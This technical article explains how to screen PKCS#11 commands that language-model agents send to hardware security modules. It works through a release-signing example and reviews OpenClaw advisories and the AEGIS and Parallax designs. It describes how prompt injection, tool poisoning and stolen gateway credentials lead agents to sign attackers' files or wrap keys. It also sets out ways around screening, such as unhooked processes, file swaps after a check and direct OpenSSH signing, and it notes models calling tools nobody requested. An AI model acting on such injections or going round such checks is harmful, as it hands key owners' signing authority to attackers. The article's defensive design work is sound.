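# Screening commands from compromised language-model interfaces before they reach hardware security modules

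## What is a hardware security module, and what changes when a language model sends its commands?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them for operations such as signing and decrypting, without releasing them. A program that needs a signature sends data to the device and gets the signature back, and the private key never enters the program's memory. Organisations use HSMs for keys whose theft would be hard to repair, such as those a certificate authority uses to sign website certificates or a software company uses to sign its releases. Smart cards and trusted platform modules (TPMs), the small security chips in many computers, do the same job on a smaller scale.

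Most hardware security modules (HSMs) accept commands through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface also called Cryptoki. OASIS (2026), the consortium that maintains it, approved version 3.2 as a full standard in July 2026. For most of the interface's history, the programs that used it were predictable. For example, a build server ran the same script every night and requested the same kind of signature. Language-model agents are now taking over some of this work. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes agents that sign Git commits, certify documents and attest release artifacts for the people who run them. These agents' requests depend partly on text that strangers wrote. A validation layer is software or hardware, outside the model, that allows, refuses or escalates each command before the HSM executes it.

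### What the device protects

Every key in an HSM carries attributes, stored properties that determine what the device will do with it. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) explains two that limit copying. A key marked "sensitive" cannot leave the device in plaintext, and a key marked "unextractable" cannot leave it even in encrypted form, although the device can still use it. No later command can remove either marking. However, the sensitive marking is off by default for secret (symmetric) keys, so whoever creates the key has to ask for it.

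Neither marking limits how often or for what purpose the device uses the key. OASIS notes that once a normal user has logged in, "the user may perform any operation supported by the token", where "token" is the PKCS#11 word for the device as a program sees it. Other attributes narrow this somewhat, since a key without the signing attribute cannot sign. But they don't restrict the reason for using a key, so a release key with the signing attribute can sign anything.

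An HSM prevents an attacker from copying a signing key, though he may still be able to misuse it. A thief with a copy can sign anything on his own computer for as long as anyone trusts the matching public key, and the owner may never find out. An attacker who can only send commands needs continued access, and every signature he obtains has to come from the device, which gives the owner a place to screen requests. This may not help much if screening fails even once, because a customer's computer will accept a malicious update with a valid signature whether the attacker copied the key or only sent commands to the HSM.

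### One signing request, step by step

Suppose that a software company signs its releases with a private key, R, which it keeps in an HSM. A signing program goes through roughly these steps:

1. The program starts the Cryptoki library and opens a session, a logical connection to the device. It receives a session handle, a number that identifies the connection.
2. It logs in, usually with a PIN. The login covers every session that the same application has open with the device.
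3. It searches the device for R and receives a key handle, a number that refers to the key without revealing its value.
4. It calls the function C_SignInit with the session handle, the key handle and a mechanism, which is the cryptographic algorithm and mode to use (RSA with a particular padding scheme, for example).
5. It calls C_Sign with the data.
6. The device computes the signature and returns it.

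The device makes its main checks at the fourth step. According to *Signing and MACing functions*, documentation from the HSM manufacturer Thales, C_SignInit fails if the device requires a login and the session has none. Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, which describes an older version of the interface, also requires the key's signing attribute to be true. The owner can also attach a list of allowed mechanisms to a key. The device checks the data much less. OASIS defines error codes for data of the wrong length or form, and another for a signature request that the user rejects, but the user makes that judgement. The device could hardly make it alone, because it often receives only a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. The hash of a malicious file looks no different from that of a good one.

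PKCS#11 has a stricter setting, off by default, that requires the PIN again for each signature or decryption. This helps when a person types the PIN on a separate keypad. If the signing program holds the PIN, it will supply it for bad requests as well as good ones.

Signing is one part of a large interface. The specification of version 3.2 defines just over a hundred functions, most of them variants or housekeeping. For screening, the commands fall into eight families:

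| Family | Main PKCS#11 functions | What it does | Possible result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | C_SignInit, C_Sign | Produces a signature or authentication code | A malicious file or message passes as genuine |
| Decrypt | C_DecryptInit, C_Decrypt | Turns ciphertext into plaintext | Confidential data reaches an attacker |
| Wrap | C_WrapKey | Encrypts one key under another so that it can leave the device | A key leaves in a form that an attacker can later decrypt |
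| Unwrap | C_UnwrapKey | Decrypts a wrapped key inside the device | An attacker's key enters the device |
| Generate | C_GenerateKey, C_GenerateKeyPair | Creates new keys | A key appears with attributes that its owner would not have chosen |
| Change attributes | C_SetAttributeValue | Modifies a key's stored properties | A key gains a use that its owner had withheld |
| Delete | C_DestroyObject | Removes a key or other object | The owner loses the ability to sign or decrypt |
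| Administer | C_InitToken, C_InitPIN, C_SetPIN | Initialises the device and sets PINs | A new PIN locks the owner out |

The interface has some coarse protection against what the last few rows describe. A separate role, the security officer, initialises the device and sets the user's first PIN. A program can also open a read-only session, in which it cannot create, change or delete keys stored permanently on the device. A read-only session still allows signing, decrypting and wrapping, because these operations write nothing to the device.

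### From text to an HSM command

A language model produces text, which can affect an HSM only if other software interprets it. The LLM interface is the model and the software that feeds it text and turns its output into commands. This software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a set of arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request for a program to carry out an action, and the software passes the request on.

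Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server provides the tools. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, adds their descriptions to the model's input, and sends the server any calls that the model writes. For an HSM, the server is an adapter that translates between MCP and PKCS#11. If a developer types "please sign the build of version 4.2", the model might write a call to a tool named sign_file, with the file's name and the label R as arguments. The adapter opens the file, computes its hash, finds the handle for R and carries out the steps above. It then returns the signature, and the model reports that the job is done.

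In this arrangement, the adapter uses its own PIN to log in to the HSM. It may log in when it starts and stay logged in all day, converting every well-formed tool call into an authenticated HSM command. The login proves that the adapter is connected but provides no evidence about why the model wrote a call. MCP defines the form of a call, but according to Sambrook and Sovio, it has no built-in authentication or authorisation, so whoever deploys it must enforce privileges.

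The owner of a fixed script can read its code and know in advance which commands it will send. A language model's commands depend on all the text in its input, including documents, emails and web pages that the owner has never seen. PKCS#11 and the HSM work as before, but outsiders can now influence which commands are sent by writing text that the model reads.

### Where compromise can enter

The most familiar route is through the content the model reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that content for the model to follow. The attacker only needs a way to put text into an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository, and doesn't need a password or a software flaw. The injection template in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for these attacks, is worded as an important message from the user, with a request to do something else before the assigned task. When Sambrook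 and Sovio tried such text on three models with a signing tool and no screening, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded.

Attackers can also reach the model through tool descriptions, which it reads to learn what its tools do. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides malicious instructions in these descriptions and does not need to touch the document that the user wants signed. Checking a tool once, at installation, may not be enough. Sambrook and Sovio point to MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), a flaw in a code editor with MCP support. The editor kept trusting an MCP configuration by its name after someone had edited it, so an attacker could swap in a malicious command after the user had approved the configuration once.

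Even if the model behaves perfectly, an attacker can also change or forge the commands that reach the HSM. Many agents run behind a gateway, a server that relays messages between the users, the model and the tools. Whoever controls the gateway can alter a request before the model sees it, or rewrite a tool call afterwards. Someone who has stolen a session's credentials can bypass the model and send requests in the agent's name.

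Finally, a model can send wrong commands even without an attacker. Models sometimes call tools that nobody asked them to call, or fill in an argument wrongly. For example, a model might send the HSM a command to sign last week's build because its name resembles this week's, and that command would still be valid.

### OpenClaw

Several of these weaknesses appeared in 2026 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users run on their own machines. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and by early February it had more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (Sergey, 2026, *OpenClaw security 101*). It connects language models to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and gives the models access to the user's files, email, browser and command line.

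Sambrook and Sovio use OpenClaw to motivate their own design. They report that it lost private keys in under five minutes to instructions injected through an email. This second-hand account deserves some caution. They cite OpenClaw's security policy and a news article, but the article's headline is about an infostealer, a type of malware that copies credentials from an infected computer, not a malicious email. The security policy does support their general point, since it describes the agent as "not a trusted principal".

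Published security advisories are firmer evidence, though on narrower points. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), an entry in its database of software flaws, describes a case in which text that influenced the model could affect where credentials were sent. When the model's tool call named a gateway address on the local machine, affected versions of OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to that address along with the message. The restriction to local addresses limits the damage, because an attacker would need something listening on the same computer.

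Other flaws exposed credentials without involving the model. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), OpenClaw's Mac application put the gateway's token and password into a web address when it opened the control panel, and the panel then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-43528* describes a flaw that let a client with permission to read the configuration obtain keys and credentials that the software should have blanked out. Replacing a stolen token did not always help, because OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.15 loaded their login settings only at startup and kept accepting tokens that the owner had revoked, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026). A University of Hong Kong security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, counted more than 900 gateways open to the internet without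 authentication.

The credentials in these advisories were OpenClaw's own, not HSM PINs. But anyone who holds the gateway's credentials can direct the agent to use any of its tools. If one of those tools is an HSM adapter, that person can send commands to the HSM.

An HSM would have helped with the reported key leak. Sambrook and Sovio compare the usual alternatives, which are plaintext files, software vaults that hand out a key on request, and isolated containers that receive the key only while they run. Each alternative leaves the key in ordinary memory at some point, where a sufficiently privileged program can read it. An HSM removes that exposure, but an attacker who can get the agent to use the key for him doesn't need to read it.

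### The confused deputy and the threat model

In computer science, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Here the deputy is the LLM interface, which has a login to the HSM and the right to request signatures. The author of a malicious email has neither, but can send the interface text. Sambrook and Sovio find the same difficulty in the HSM itself, where any request that arrives through a valid session succeeds, whatever the operator meant.

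A validation layer has to stop unauthorised commands, meaning commands that the key's owner did not approve, even if they are well formed and authenticated. The term is broader than "confused deputy" because it also covers a model's own mistakes, where nobody is exploiting anything. A validation layer cannot tell whether a command is authorised by inspecting the command alone. If the owner approved one signature on a file and the model requests two, the requests can be identical even though the second is unauthorised. The layer therefore needs some record of what the owner approved, or a rule that substitutes for that record.

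The threat model treats the language model, the content it reads, the descriptions of its tools and the gateway that carries its traffic as untrusted. An attacker may therefore make the LLM interface send any command it is able to send, as often as he likes and in any order. The validation layer, its host computer and the HSM are trusted. Sambrook and Sovio make similar assumptions. They treat the agent as untrusted whether it is manipulated, mistaken or running under a forged identity, and they exclude a compromised operating-system kernel, physical attacks on the HSM and attacks that infer secrets from the timing of PKCS#11 operations.

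Distrusting the model entirely is reasonable because the key's owner cannot count on it to refuse injected instructions. Some models refuse most of them, but this resistance varies between versions, fine-tuning can remove it, and the company that trains the model, not the key's owner, controls it.

Trusting the host is the riskier assumption. OASIS cautions that a rogue application on the operating system may obtain the PIN or change commands on their way to the device. Sensitive keys would still stay secret, but the attacker could make the HSM perform operations that nobody requested. A validation layer on a compromised host would not prevent this, however good its rules were.

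### A running example

The software company now gives its release work to an LLM agent, the release assistant. The assistant can read the project's public issue tracker and is allowed to request signatures with release key R. Its general-purpose adapter also exposes the rest of PKCS#11.

The same HSM holds K, a secret key that encrypts customers' data. K is sensitive, so it cannot leave the device in plaintext. It is extractable, though, because the company uses the HSM's wrapping function to make encrypted backups of its keys.

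A release manager approves the build of version 4.2 and asks the assistant to sign it. The assistant checks the issue tracker for open problems and finds a report from an outsider. The report mixes ordinary complaints with an injected paragraph that tells the assistant to sign a different file first and then export K.

If the model complies, the adapter computes the hash of the wrong file and asks the HSM to sign it with R. The session is logged in, R is permitted to sign and the mechanism is allowed, so the HSM returns a valid signature. Customers' computers will accept the attacker's file as a genuine release. At the HSM, this request differs from the one the manager wanted only in the 32-byte hash, since both use the same function, key and mechanism.

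Exporting K takes a little more work. The HSM rejects a direct request for K's value because K is sensitive, but it accepts a request to wrap K under another key, and K leaves the device in encrypted form. (If the company had marked K unextractable, the HSM would have rejected this request too, but the company could not have backed K up.) The attacker still has to decrypt the wrapped key, and may be able to do so with an ordinary decrypt command. A release assistant has no reason to wrap keys, so a rule that checked only the function name would stop the export, though it would still allow the wrong signature.

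## Where must the screening layer sit so that no command can go round it?

A validation layer can refuse only the commands that pass through it. The general requirements for such a layer date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Defences at the time kept outsiders away from a machine but did little to stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. A manipulated LLM interface poses the same problem for an HSM, because it has a legitimate login.

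### The reference monitor

The Air Force's study panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) requires the monitor to check every access, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the underlying idea to Lampson and to Graham and Denning.

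If a system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Anderson illustrated the problem with GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but those programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

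For an HSM, "every access" means every command using the protected key that any program can send to the device, not only the model's tool calls. If a nightly backup script has its own PIN and connects directly, the owner has to trust that script as much as the validation layer.

The layer's rules, its record of what the owner approved and the settings that turn it on must also be protected from tampering. For their comparison runs, Sambrook and Sovio switched off their software checks by setting three configuration variables to zero. In production, an agent that could edit those variables could switch off the checks too.

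The size requirement favours a narrow interface. Signing a release needs only a few of PKCS#11's functions. Anderson thought that even the insecure machines of 1972 could support a reasonably secure database query service if users could only submit queries, not write programs. Similarly, an agent with a single signing tool is much easier to contain than one with a command line. Penetration testing is no substitute for keeping the layer small because, as Anderson noted, a system's security is still unknown after hired attackers fail to break in.

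### Four possible positions

A request from the release assistant passes through the agent program, the MCP server, the PKCS#11 library and finally the HSM. The owner could put a check at any of these points.

| Position | Information available there | Who could disable the check | Compromise it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent program | Tool name and arguments, and possibly the conversation | Anyone who can change the agent program or start another one | A manipulated model, while the agent program is intact |
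| MCP server | Tool name, arguments, file contents and the owner's recorded approvals | Administrators of the server's account or host | A manipulated model and a compromised agent program, if the server runs under a separate account |
| Proxy at the PKCS#11 interface | Function, key, mechanism and data (often just a hash) from every program that connects | Administrators of the proxy's host | A compromised MCP server as well |
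| Custom code inside the HSM | Every command that the device passes to that code | HSM administrators with the right to load code | A compromised host computer as well |

Placing the check closer to the key lets it cover more routes but gives it less context. An MCP server, which sits close to the model, can open the file that the assistant submits for signing and compare it with the build that the release manager approved. A PKCS#11 proxy such as Caml Crush may receive only the file's 32-byte hash, but it can screen commands from every program that connects through it, including those unrelated to the assistant.

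Some manufacturers let customers load their own code into an HSM, which is the only place where screening still works after an attacker takes over the host. That code has no more context than the proxy, though, and a programming mistake in it could expose the keys. The release manager could supply the missing context by signing each approval with a personal key on a different computer, so that the code inside the HSM could verify the approval before using R. For most organisations, an MCP server with a PKCS#11 proxy behind it is probably more practical. The server can evaluate files, and the proxy limits the damage if someone compromises the server.

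### AEGIS and Parallax

Two systems from 2026, neither specific to HSMs, separate checking from the model's reasoning in different ways. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that starts with a hook inside the agent program. One added line of code modifies the libraries the program uses to communicate with the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the hook pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking server.

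The server extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. It treats anything nested more deeply as suspicious. It then applies the owner's policies and returns a decision to allow, block or wait for a person.

The checks therefore run outside the agent program, but the hook that enforces them runs inside it. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not defend against tool calls issued outside the modified software. An agent with a command line could start a second program without the hook, and the server would never receive that program's calls. AEGIS is easy to install and supports 14 agent frameworks. It may well stop a manipulated model in an otherwise uncompromised program, but it offers little protection against an attacker who controls the program itself.

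*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) removes the agent program's ability to act. The agent runs in an operating-system process that has no access to files and can connect only to the model's provider and to a second process, the engine. The engine checks each action the agent proposes and carries out those that pass. The two processes share no memory, and the agent cannot read or change the engine's rules.

The engine's validator checks proposed actions with fixed rules first, then pattern matching and a small trained classifier, then a separate language model that receives the action but not the conversation, and finally a human reviewer. Most actions need only the early stages. Calls to MCP servers pass through the same validator, so an HSM adapter could sit behind it.

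Parallax also tests this separation each time it starts. The agent process tries to write a file, read a file on the host, open a forbidden network connection and reach the engine through the operating system. If any of these attempts succeeds, Parallax does not start. An HSM owner could add a similar test, in which the agent's account tries to load the PKCS#11 library and connect to the device directly.

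### Who holds the login

If the release assistant had access to a command line and the HSM's PIN, an injected instruction could make it run a short program that loads the PKCS#11 library, logs in and requests a signature without going through the validation layer. The layer, not the assistant, must therefore hold the PIN. The assistant needs only a credential for sending requests to the layer.

The layer also needs its own process. A PKCS#11 login applies to a whole application, so a layer running as a library inside the agent program would log in the rest of that program too. A separate process under the same user account may not be enough, because one program can often attach to another and read its memory. Secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens* (2016), a study of five smartcards and USB tokens, recommends running the login and the PKCS#11 library with different privileges from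 the application. Separating the library requires no change to the application, but separating the login does.

Sambrook and Sovio put both the PIN and the PKCS#11 session in their MCP server. The agent refers to keys by random identifiers, which the server translates into real key handles using a table. The server stores this table encrypted because anyone who could alter it might make a familiar identifier point to a different key.

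### Hiding the owner's functions

The owner needs functions that the agent must not have, such as approving a request the layer has held back. Sambrook and Sovio give the agent six tools for listing keys, reading files, fetching web pages and signing three kinds of content. Four other tools are available only to the operator. One registers a payload commitment, a hash of the approved content, before the model reads any untrusted material.

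If the release assistant could call that function, the attacker would need to add only one instruction to the injected paragraph in the issue tracker, telling the assistant to register the hash of the attacker's file before asking for the signature. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, a new commitment replaces the old one, so the registered hash would match the file's and the check would pass. With access to the approval function, the assistant could also approve its own requests.

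Leaving these functions out of the agent's tool list isn't enough, because a compromised agent program can send a call to any tool whose name it can guess. The server also has to reject operator calls that arrive on the agent's connection. Sambrook and Sovio list one of the four functions, which opens a session, as hidden from the agent, but in their description of the protocol the agent calls it. Anyone adopting the design would need to resolve this inconsistency first.

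Parallax has a related weakness. Its agent begins with a single tool for loading others, and Fokou argues that an attacker can abuse only the tools loaded at that moment. But the agent's own process handles the loading, so a compromised agent could load more. The restriction is firmer for the child agents to which the main agent delegates work, because the main agent chooses their tools when it creates them and they have no tool for loading more.

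### Second routes to the same key

Developers can sign Git commits with OpenSSH, a standard program for secure remote login that can also use keys on a PKCS#11 device. Sambrook and Sovio show that one line in OpenSSH's configuration file connects it to the HSM, after which Git can obtain signatures as usual. They present this as an advantage but also warn about it. OpenSSH communicates with the device directly, so none of the checks in their server apply. If the agent can run shell commands on that computer and the same key is available there, an ordinary `git commit` command produces a signature without any screening.

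A development team might well choose the unscreened route for innocent reasons. In Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, the screened tool for signing commits signs the commit's message and a fingerprint of its files. Git verifies signatures on a different object, which also includes the time and the previous commit. Until someone extends the prototype, a team that wants signatures Git can verify has to use the unscreened route.

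Sambrook and Sovio recommend separate keys for people's tools and for the agent, or separate slots with distinct PINs (in PKCS#11, a slot is where a program finds a device). They also recommend keeping the OpenSSH configuration off any computer the agent can reach. Distinct PINs are safer, since one login normally gives access to all the private keys on a device. Even separate keys help only if the recipients distinguish between them. If customers' computers accept releases signed with either key, an attacker will use the one without screening.

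A second route can run below the PKCS#11 interface. The PKCS#11 library is ordinary software on the host that translates each command into lower-level messages for the device. Secgroup examined these messages on the five smartcards and tokens and found that some restrictions on key use existed only in the library, so a program that addressed the device directly could ignore them. The researchers had begun this work after at least one manufacturer responded to earlier attacks by updating its library but not the device.

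These were small devices, and the study is ten years old, so it doesn't show that current HSMs in data centres have the same weakness. But an owner who relies on a key attribute to prevent wrapping, for example, should confirm that the device itself enforces it. A PKCS#11 proxy cannot screen messages sent below the PKCS#11 level, so the owner has to make sure that only the screening layer's account can open the USB port or network connection to the HSM.

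### Executing the command that the layer checked

A check is also useless if the agent can change the request after the layer approves it. Suppose the layer reads the file for version 4.2, finds that its hash matches the approved one, and gives the adapter the file's name to sign. The adapter then opens the file again. If the release assistant can write to that folder, it may have replaced the file in the meantime. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To avoid it, the layer should read the file once, into memory that the agent cannot change, and send the HSM the same hash that it checked.

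Human review lengthens the delay between screening a file and signing it. AEGIS and Parallax both give the reviewer five minutes to respond, which is long enough for someone to swap the file. The screening layer should keep a copy of exactly what the reviewer approved and sign that copy.

At the PKCS#11 interface, one signature takes at least two calls: C_SignInit, which specifies the key, and C_Sign, which supplies the data. A proxy has to judge them together and prevent another program from using the session in between. Long data can arrive in pieces through C_SignUpdate, and the proxy must then withhold the final call until it has examined every piece.

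AEGIS has such a gap by design. Its server returns a decision, and the agent program then makes the tool call. An uncompromised program makes the call that the server examined, but nothing outside the program ensures that it does. In Parallax and in Sambrook and Sovio's server, the trusted side carries out the operation itself, so the agent cannot alter the request after it is checked.

A check that covers only a file's name may still miss harmful contents. Fokou acknowledges that Parallax evaluates a command to run a script without analysing the script's contents. An agent could write a harmful script in one permitted action and run it in another. A signing layer that approved "release-4.2.zip" by its name would have the same problem.

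### Refusing when the layer fails

If the layer crashes or loses its connection to the rules, it has to refuse commands until it recovers. Otherwise an attacker could get a signature by sending input that crashes the layer. Parallax blocks an action when a classifier crashes, a message is unreadable or the evaluating model takes too long to answer. It also treats a person's silence as a refusal, as Sambrook and Sovio's server does.

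Parallax makes two exceptions, which are risky for an HSM. If its trained classifier is missing at startup, it logs one warning and continues with pattern matching alone. It also limits the evaluating model to 100 calls a day by default, then relies on the earlier stages. Fokou considers those stages safe by themselves, but the evaluating model blocked 73 of the attacks in Fokou's own tests. A layer in front of a release key should refuse to sign when one of its required checks is unavailable.

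Blocking legitimate commands can lead people to bypass the screening layer. When Sambrook and Sovio had 20 agents sign through one TPM at the same time, 67 of 100 signing calls failed because the chip was so slow that the agents' 300-second permissions expired before they had finished. Nobody obtained an unchecked signature. But a company that cannot sign an urgent security fix will be tempted to keep a spare PIN and a script that connects directly to the HSM, which creates another route around the screening layer. If the company needs an emergency procedure, people should hold the credentials for it, on a computer that the agent cannot reach.

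### What separation leaves unproved

Good separation prevents the model from skipping or rewriting the checks, but the checks can still be wrong. Fokou's first set of rules did not cover credential files, system files and some of Parallax's internal files, and Fokou closed these gaps only after testing exposed them. The few attacks that later succeeded under the default settings all went through the validator, which misjudged them.

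The same could happen with the release assistant. A layer in the right position, with sole control of the PIN, would still sign the attacker's file if its only rule were that the assistant may sign with R. AEGIS's 22 patterns would probably not help either, since a request to sign the wrong file need not contain suspicious text.

The owner also has to trust the separate program completely. Fokou accepts that a compromised engine would defeat all of Parallax's protections. Besides checking commands, the engine runs shell commands, controls a browser and hosts a web server, and its program file is 80 MB. A flaw in the web server could give an attacker control of the process that decides what to allow. Such a large engine is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to verify. Sambrook and Sovio's server has a milder version of the problem, because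 the program that holds the HSM session also fetches web pages for the agent. Moving the web access to another process would be safer, because the PIN could then stay with a small program that only checks requests and forwards them to the HSM.

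## How does an allow-list judge a single command?

A validation layer that controls the only route to an HSM still needs rules for what to let through. The simplest form is an allow-list, a set of explicitly permitted commands and parameters. The layer compares each command with the list and refuses anything that isn't on it. This check doesn't require inferring why the model or its user issued the command.

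*A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (Stanley-Oakes, 2018) defines an allow-list policy as a function P that takes a command's name and inputs, and returns 1 to permit the command or 0 to reject it. The definition leaves out the caller because Stanley-Oakes studies an attacker who can use every command that the policy permits. If an HSM serves several programs, its policy also needs the caller as an input. Otherwise, a permission meant for a backup program would also cover the release assistant.

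### From request to decision

When the release assistant asks for a signature, the layer can reach its decision in eight steps:

1. Identify the caller from the connection, for example by the certificate or operating-system account that opened it. A name inside the request proves nothing, because the model can write any name.
2. Parse the request into typed fields. The function must belong to a fixed set, the key name must be a short string, the mechanism must be a known PKCS#11 number and the data must be a sequence of bytes.
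3. Refuse the request if a field is missing, appears twice or has an unknown name.
4. Resolve the key name to a handle by searching the device, and refuse unless exactly one key matches.
5. Find a policy entry that matches the caller, function, key and mechanism together.
6. Check the other details against that entry. These are the mechanism's parameters, the size of the data and, for a command that creates or changes a key, all of the key's attributes.
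7. Check that the caller has some of its quota left, and count this request against it.
8. Build a new command from the checked values and send that command to the HSM.

The layer refuses a request that fails at any step, including one that no policy entry covers.

Several of these steps guard against easy mistakes. Ignoring an unknown field can be unsafe because the program behind the layer may understand the field and act on it. Repeated fields are also a risk. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format for structured data, and JSON programs differ in which value they use when a name appears twice. The layer might check a request to use R while the adapter reads the second value and uses K. The third step refuses requests with repeated fields, and the eighth adds protection by giving the adapter only the value that the layer checked.

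PKCS#11 lets whoever creates a key choose its label, even one that another key already has. If an attacker created a second key labelled R, a layer that took the first search result might use the wrong key. The layer should therefore also check the key against something the attacker cannot choose, such as a fingerprint of R's public key. It should search only for private keys, since a private key and its public counterpart often share a label.

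The fifth step has to match all four values as a combination. Suppose the owner wants the release assistant to sign with R and a backup program to wrap K. If the layer kept separate lists of permitted callers, functions and keys, each list would have two items, and together they would permit 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The owner wanted only two of these, and one of the other six would let the release assistant wrap K.

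When a command creates a key, PKCS#11 lets the caller leave some attributes unspecified, and the device then chooses the values. Stanley-Oakes assumes that a secure configuration rejects such incomplete requests, which is a good rule for a validation layer too. Stanley-Oakes also rules out wrapping with public keys, because anyone who has the public key can encrypt a key they chose, and the device would then import the attacker's key as if it were genuine.

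Only the quota in the seventh step requires memory. The layer has to check and increase the count in one indivisible operation, before the HSM signs. If it updated the count afterwards, ten simultaneous requests could all pass the check before any of them was counted.

### A policy for the release assistant

The software company's policy could be as short as this:

```
default: refuse

allow:
  caller:     release-assistant
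  function:   sign
  key:        R, matched by public-key fingerprint
  mechanism:  RSA-PSS, SHA-256, 32-byte salt
  data:       exactly 32 bytes
  quota:      2 per day

allow:
  caller:     backup-program
  function:   wrap
  key:        K, under backup key B only
  mechanism:  AES key wrap
  quota:      1 per day
```

RSA-PSS is a standard method of padding a hash before signing it with RSA, and the salt is a random value that goes into the padding. The quota of two allows for one release and one retry. Suppose that the release assistant sends the following six commands, in this order, on a single day:

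| Command | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the hash of the approved 4.2 build with R, using RSA-PSS | Allow | Every field matches the assistant's entry |
| Wrap K under another key | Refuse | The assistant has no entry for wrapping |
| Sign a 32-byte value with R, using raw RSA | Refuse | The entry permits only RSA-PSS |
| Sign a hash with R, with an extra field that claims the manager's approval | Refuse | The extra field is unknown |
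| Sign the hash of the attacker's file with R, using RSA-PSS | Allow | Every field matches the assistant's entry |
| Sign the hash of an urgent security fix with R, using RSA-PSS | Refuse | The assistant has used its quota |

The second command is the key export from the injected paragraph in the issue tracker. The layer stops it even if the attacker completely controls the model. The third command, a raw RSA operation, is less obviously dangerous. The device applies the private key to whatever number the caller supplies, without adding padding. The caller can therefore prepare the padding himself and get a signature in a format that the owner never meant to permit.

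The fifth command is the attack that succeeds. It differs from the first only in the hash, so stricter limits on caller, function, key, mechanism or size would not stop it.

The quota limits the damage to two signatures a day, though one malicious release may be enough for the attacker. A quota of one would help slightly more if the attacker's request arrived first. The manager's own request would then fail and somebody would probably investigate, although the attacker would already have a signature.

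### Why the layer should parse commands

Searching the text of each request for suspicious words, which is roughly how AEGIS uses its 22 attack patterns, is simpler but works poorly for HSM commands. A rule against the word "wrap" would block a request to sign a file called gift-wrap-2.0.zip. A rule against CKM_RSA_X_509, the PKCS#11 name for raw RSA, would miss a request that gave the mechanism's number, which an attacker could write as 3, 0x3 or 0x00000003. The layer parses all of these to the integer 3 and then only needs to compare it with 13, the number for RSA-PSS.

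Web developers have dealt with a similar problem since the late 1990s. Most databases accept queries in a language called SQL, and early web applications often built these queries by pasting a visitor's input into SQL text. A shop might look up orders with the condition `WHERE customer = 'Smith'`, where "Smith" came from a web form. If the visitor's input contained a quotation mark, the database treated it as the end of the name and interpreted the rest as SQL. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker could use this to add a condition that was always true and receive every customer's orders.

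Many developers responded by filtering quotation marks out of the input or blocking words that appeared in known attacks. Attackers got around these filters with other spellings and encodings, or by using numeric fields, where they didn't need a quotation mark. The filters also mishandled legitimate names that contain an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

Parameterised queries were a much better solution. The application sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as `WHERE customer = ?`, and supplies the customer's name separately. The database treats the name only as a value, so no combination of characters in it can change the query's structure. Placeholders cannot stand for table names, so careful developers choose those from a fixed list.

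A validation layer can treat a model's output the way a parameterised query treats user input. The model supplies values for a few fields, and the layer chooses the function and key from its own list. Text in a file name then remains a file name, even if it looks like a command. However, a parameterised query doesn't check whether a customer is entitled to see the order whose number he entered. Similarly, a correctly parsed signing request can still contain the wrong hash.

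The comparison with SQL applies only to the model's output. The model's input has no dependable equivalent of a placeholder, so parsing the output doesn't prevent prompt injection, though it limits what an injected instruction can do.

Parsing also fails if the checker interprets a command differently from the program that executes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs shell commands on a developer's computer and asks for confirmation before running any that its rules don't already permit. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that an error in how Claude Code parsed commands (CVE-2025-54795) could let an attacker who was able to place text in the model's input run an untrusted command without that confirmation. Anthropic corrected the error in version 1.0.20.

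Shell commands are particularly hard to check because one command can contain others and the shell interprets the text again after the check. A signing request is far simpler, with about half a dozen fields and nothing nested inside them. The last step of the procedure also keeps the model's original text from reaching the HSM, which removes most of the chances for the checker and the HSM to interpret a request differently.

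### Caml Crush

Caml Crush is an open-source proxy that filters PKCS#11 commands. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, presented it in 2014, long before language models sent commands to HSMs. It was meant for owners of devices with known weaknesses. In *Buy it, use it, break it . . . fix it*, Benadjila, Calderon and Daubignard explain that these owners could test a device for flaws but could not repair it themselves. Manufacturers release very little of their source code and are unlikely to fix models they consider obsolete, even if customers still use them.

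A command passes through Caml Crush as follows:

1. The application loads Caml Crush's client library in place of the manufacturer's PKCS#11 library.
2. The client library converts each call into a message and sends it to the proxy, either on the same computer or over a network. An encrypted connection with certificates on both sides can protect the message, which may contain the device's PIN.
3. The proxy applies its filter in a process that serves only this client.
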